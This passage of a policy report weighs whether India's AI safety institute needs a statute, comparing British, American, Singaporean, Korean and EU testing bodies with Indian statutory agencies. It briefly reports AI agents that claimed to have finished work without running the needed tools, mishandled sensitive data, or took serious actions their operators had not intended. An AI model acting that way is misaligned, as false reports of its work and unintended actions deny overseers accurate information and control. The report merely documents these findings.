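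The final objection is that no company has to give the network access to anything. Sridhar is right that voluntary testing is much like self-regulation, since the companies with the most to hide can decline. But she overstates the case when she says an institute without powers cannot provide meaningful scrutiny. Britain's institute had tested five models by June 2024 without any regulatory powers, according to Mohanty and Bharadwaj. Anyone can also test a model once it is on sale, and an embarrassing public result can affect customers and ministers.

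Some people who oppose a general AI law still want better testing. Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that India mostly uses models made elsewhere, so a blanket law would burden start-ups and the Indian offices of multinationals. He favours binding rules for those who use AI for hiring, lending, insurance or public services, but would keep the rules for model developers voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains a model at the largest scale or a system causes widespread harm. His immediate priority is independent testing. Another writer in ThePrint fears that too much regulation would stifle Indian founders, but still wants safety tests for large foundation models.

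### Testing a foreign model before release

Suppose a foreign company plans to release a powerful new model in India next month. The government fears the model could help criminals attack banks and wants it tested first.

Under a network, the hub would have to ask a foreign company for access to its model. Because the company could not be a partner, it and the hub would first need an agreement on access and secrecy. If the company agreed, the hub could send the language tests to some Cells and the security tests to others. The company could let the Cells use the model on the company's own servers, so they would not need hardware that IndiaAI refuses to pay for. After the tests, the company might fix the problems the Cells found, or it might release the model without fixing them.

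If it refused, the Cells could start work on release day. A delay of a few weeks may not matter much when the concern is bias or poor answers in Indian languages, but it could matter when a model can hack into a bank.

In March 2024 the ministry tried a stronger approach without a new law, telling AI companies to get government permission before releasing "unreliable" models. An industry backlash ended the demand after about two weeks, Pattanaik recounts, and the revised version focused on notices and labels, according to Nandi. Sridhar writes that the original raised many questions about its scope and legality. A similar order today would probably meet the same objections.

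The ministry might instead threaten to withdraw a company's "safe harbour", the legal protection that online intermediaries have against liability for what their users post. Nadkarni reports that the WhatsApp dispute led people to ask whether the ministry was using these rules to approve products before launch. It is uncertain whether the threat would work for AI models, because only intermediaries have this protection. Asked in Parliament whether chatbots count as intermediaries, Jitin Prasada replied that it depends on the service and what it does.

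A better option may be to regulate the company's customers. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, can already give binding instructions to banks, and Business Standard notes that its *Financial Stability Report* has identified AI as a new operational risk. The Reserve Bank could tell banks not to connect the model to their systems until the network had tested it. That would give the company a commercial reason to cooperate and fit Mangalwedhe's preference for rules on use. It would not address criminals who use the model from outside a bank.

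A statutory adviser would also have to ask companies for access to their unreleased models. Its Act could make testing a permanent duty, punish staff who leaked a company's secrets, and protect the right to publish results. Companies might then be more willing to share their models, and the adviser could announce when one refused. The ministry could let a network do the same, but a future minister could quickly change that policy. Under either arrangement, a company could still release its model on schedule.

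A statutory regulator could require the company to give it access, and delay the release until it did. Parliament would first have to decide which models the power covers, how long a test may take and how a company can appeal. The regulator would also need staff able to test the model. Without them, it could delay the release for three months and learn very little. The company might decide not to release the model in India, which would hurt the many Indian businesses that build on foreign models. And if the company published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, people in India could get copies from abroad whatever the regulator ordered.

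Indian law also cannot bind the government of the company's home country. In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on two models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required it to restrict access by foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended all access, then restored it within two weeks to more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions, as Kulkarni recounts in Business Standard. Under such controls, an Indian regulator could ban a model from the Indian market but could not make the company show it to Indian inspectors. India would then have to rely on tests by the American government or its partners. In October Vaishnaw urged the leading AI countries to agree on shared principles for evaluating AI, according to EconoTimes. Shared principles would make foreign test results easier to use, though India would probably still have to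 run its own tests in Indian languages.

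## What do comparable institutions show?

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading companies' models before release, although no law obliges the companies to allow it. South Korea wrote its institute into national law, but the institute has six people testing models. Both cases suggest that a statute matters less for access to models and for output than its supporters might hope, but Britain has advantages India lacks.

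### Five foreign designs

On its website in June 2026, the AI Security Institute described itself as a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million in annual funding and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It also has strong political backing. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI and became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day.

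The American counterpart belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. From 2025 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST now lists it under a third name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It relies on voluntary agreements. NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing before release. The Washington think tank IFP puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too little for its tasks.

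Singapore's government chose an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. This is close to what Chaudhuri proposed for India. The centre has had a $50 million public grant since October 2022, but the grant covers all of its research on digital trust, so it doesn't show what the safety institute alone costs.

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a government research institute. It began with eight staff on loan from ETRI and acted as the hub for a consortium of 24 companies and institutions (Asia Business Daily, *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*). This structure resembles the Indian plan, except that Korea's central staff run the model tests themselves. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month after the institute opened, and the Act took effect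 on 22 January 2026 (Lee 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). Article 12 of the Act covers the institute.

The EU's AI Office was also created before the law it enforces. According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), the European Commission set it up by a decision of 24 January 2024. The AI Act came into force about six months later, and the Office's main enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks, as the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

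Most of the staff figures come from two news reports. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) gives numbers that a Korean lawmaker collected for several countries. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the European figures, which came from a Commission official. A dash marks a missing figure or an unclear position.

| Body | Legal basis | Budget | Technical staff | Access before release | One documented result |
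|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Office of a government department | £66 million a year | More than 100 | Yes, voluntary | Measured how fast models' hacking ability grows |
| US centre at NIST | Office of a standards agency | About $15 million | 34 evaluation staff | Yes, voluntary | Assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Government designation of a university centre | — | — | — | Tested AI agents for data leaks with Korea |
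| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | ₩8.9 billion (about $6 million) in 2026 | 6 | — | Tested 42 models in 16 months |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, then the AI Act | — | 38 in the AI safety team | Can demand access for evaluation | Code of practice that most large developers signed |

### Does access come from a law?

The two bodies with clear access to unreleased models obtained it by agreement. They also have the advantage of location. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and most of the other leading Western developers are American. A company has many reasons to stay on good terms with its home government, so India could copy the British institute exactly and still get less access.

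Korea is a better guide for India, since the leading developers are foreign there too. In 2026 it reached agreements with the three developers whose models India would probably most want to test. Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, reports that the science ministry signed with Google DeepMind in April and Anthropic in June, and that the AI safety institute signed with OpenAI the day before the Anthropic deal. The OpenAI agreement covers methods for testing high-risk uses, and the two sides plan joint evaluations using the institute's Korean-language data. The reported terms do not include access before release, but they suggest that a small institute can offer a foreign company something it lacks, such as local-language test data. India, with its many languages, could offer more.

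The AI Basic Act probably had little to do with these deals, which are voluntary, and it didn't bring much money. By the lawmaker's figures, the British institute's budget is almost 14 times the Korean institute's. Korea's testers have five servers for AI work, two of them rented, and the lawmaker's office doubts that these are enough to test the largest models properly. Even so, the Korean institute's budget for this year alone is roughly ₹50 crore, more than twice what India's Safe and Trusted AI pillar gets over five years.

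Being in an Act hasn't made the Korean institute independent either. It still belongs to ETRI, under the science ministry. The lawmaker, Lee Jeong-heon, wants to amend the Act to give it legal independence and control of its own budget and hiring. A year earlier, the think tank ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) recommended amending Article 12 so that the institute could test systems already in use and publish the findings. Both proposals would add independence or powers that people often assume a statutory body already has.

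The Korean record also supports the worry about an institute that has to judge its own ministry's projects. Until June 2026 the institute published few details of its tests. It listed the names of 42 models and what it had tested, but not the scores. Lee Na-yeon reports that some in the industry think the institute hesitated to publish full results partly because they would expose the gap between foreign models and Korean ones, including those from a programme that the science ministry leads.

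The institute's first detailed report, written with Singapore, was more useful. It found that AI agents could do a task well and still mishandle sensitive data, and that some claimed to have finished work without running the necessary tools. The report doesn't name the models, labelling them A, B and C. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, has promised to publish as much as possible from now on unless the company concerned refuses.

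Europe's law has a clearer benefit because it applies to companies that don't want to cooperate. Meta refused to sign the code of practice, and X signed only the safety and security chapter, but the AI Act binds both. Before August 2026, the EU also depended on companies' goodwill. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model that spring, it offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said access would become mandatory "where necessary" once the AI Office had its full powers, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

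The AI Office has only 34 people in its regulation and compliance team. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Four months of enforcement is too little to judge the powers by, but the staffing problem shows that a regulator can have strong powers and still struggle to use them.

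Staff and money seem to explain output better. The British institute found that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The UK's AI minister cited that result in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). Measuring such a trend takes repeated tests on many models, and people who can design harder tests as the old ones become too easy. The American centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 needed skilled staff but no agreement with the developer, because Z.ai had published the model's weights. An Indian institute could do similar work on open models now.

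But central testing is not automatically safe. Narayan's statement lists the British institute among the organisations that reported AI agents taking serious actions their operators had not intended.

The comparison is weak. Five cases cannot separate the effects of law, money and location, particularly when the two bodies with the best access are in countries with leading developers. All five governments also have much more money per person than India's. The staff counts may not cover the same jobs, and a list of 42 tested models does not show how hard the tests were. The cases do show that an institute can get access and do useful work without a statute.

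### What ministers changed in 2025

Both governments redirected their institutes in 2025 without passing a law. In February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said in a written parliamentary statement that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit". The government announced at the same time that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

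The British change was milder than it looked. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, an early description of the institute's mission, already included both safety and security, and the institute still studies how AI could influence people's views. Its staff has also grown from about 130 in late 2024 to about 200 in September 2026. Its current difficulty is over regulation. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for rules grow.

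The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. The renamed institute's listed duties now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which puts a testing body on one side of trade disputes. NIST also renegotiated the institute's earlier agreements with developers to reflect Lutnick's directives. The institute's latest name follows President Trump's campaign to call AI "Super Intelligence", described in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026).

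Britain told its institute to leave bias alone, and an Indian minister could do the same to an executive body. Four of the 13 research projects under the IndiaAI Mission's safety pillar deal with bias or fairness. If an Act listed bias testing among the institute's functions, a minister would have to go back to Parliament to drop it. This is the strongest argument for a statute from the foreign cases, but a statute offers limited protection against a government with a secure majority. Korea amended its AI Basic Act twice before it took effect, according to the text published by its Ministry of Science and ICT (2026).

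### Three Indian bodies with their own law

India's own statutory bodies are a better guide to what Parliament would likely create. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) handles cyber-attacks, the Data Protection Board enforces privacy law, and the Anusandhan National Research Foundation funds research. None of them does an AI safety institute's work, but together they cover the main things people want from a statute: powers, independence and steady funding.

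| Body | Who appoints its leaders | Who controls its money | What it can compel | From law to working body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In | The central government | The ministry, through its yearly budget | Information, and obedience to its directions | Already working for more than five years |
| Data Protection Board | The central government, after a search committee's advice | The central government | Evidence, action after a data breach, and penalties of up to ₹250 crore | 27 months to legal establishment, before any appointments |
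| Anusandhan National Research Foundation | The Act makes the prime minister president; the government appoints the chief executive | Its board directs spending; the yearly budget supplies the public money | Nothing from companies | 13 months to the first board meeting |

CERT-In has real power but almost no independence. It began as an executive body in January 2004 and gained a statutory basis in October 2009, when section 70B of the Information Technology Act took effect. The section lets CERT-In demand information from companies and give them orders, and anyone who refuses risks up to a year in prison. In April 2022, CERT-In used this power to make organisations report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours.

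The central government provides CERT-In's director general and staff, and the agency works under the same ministry as the IndiaAI Mission. In November 2023 the government used a notification, not a new Act, to exempt CERT-In from most of the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens request official records. Parliament added CERT-In's powers to an existing law without moving the agency, which is the useful precedent for an AI institute.

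The Data Protection Board comes closest to what supporters of an independent regulator want, at least on paper. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 calls it "an independent body". But the central government appoints its members for two-year terms and can reappoint them. Senior civil servants lead the search committees that propose candidates, and the ministry's secretary chairs the one for ordinary members. A member hoping for a second term has a reason not to upset the government, which holds more personal data than almost any company. The Act also lets the government exempt its own agencies.

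The Board was also slow to set up. The Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in August 2017, and a government committee produced the first draft bill a year later. Parliament passed a different version in August 2023. The government did not legally establish the Board until November 2025, and its rules gave companies another 18 months before most of their duties began.

The Anusandhan foundation started faster, partly because it replaced an existing body, the Science and Engineering Research Board. Parliament repealed the board's 2008 Act to make way for the foundation. The new law makes the prime minister president of the foundation's governing board and two ministers its vice-presidents, which puts the foundation unusually close to the top of government. This could help it get money and attention, but it also means the foundation is not independent of the government.

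Its funding is less secure than it appears. The government announced ₹50,000 crore over five years but expected about ₹36,000 crore of that to come from companies, donors and other outside sources. The Act created funds to hold the money but did not require anyone to contribute.

The foundation's board first met in September 2024, 13 months after the Act that established it. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which did not need an Act, had still not been formally constituted 20 months after Vaishnaw announced it.
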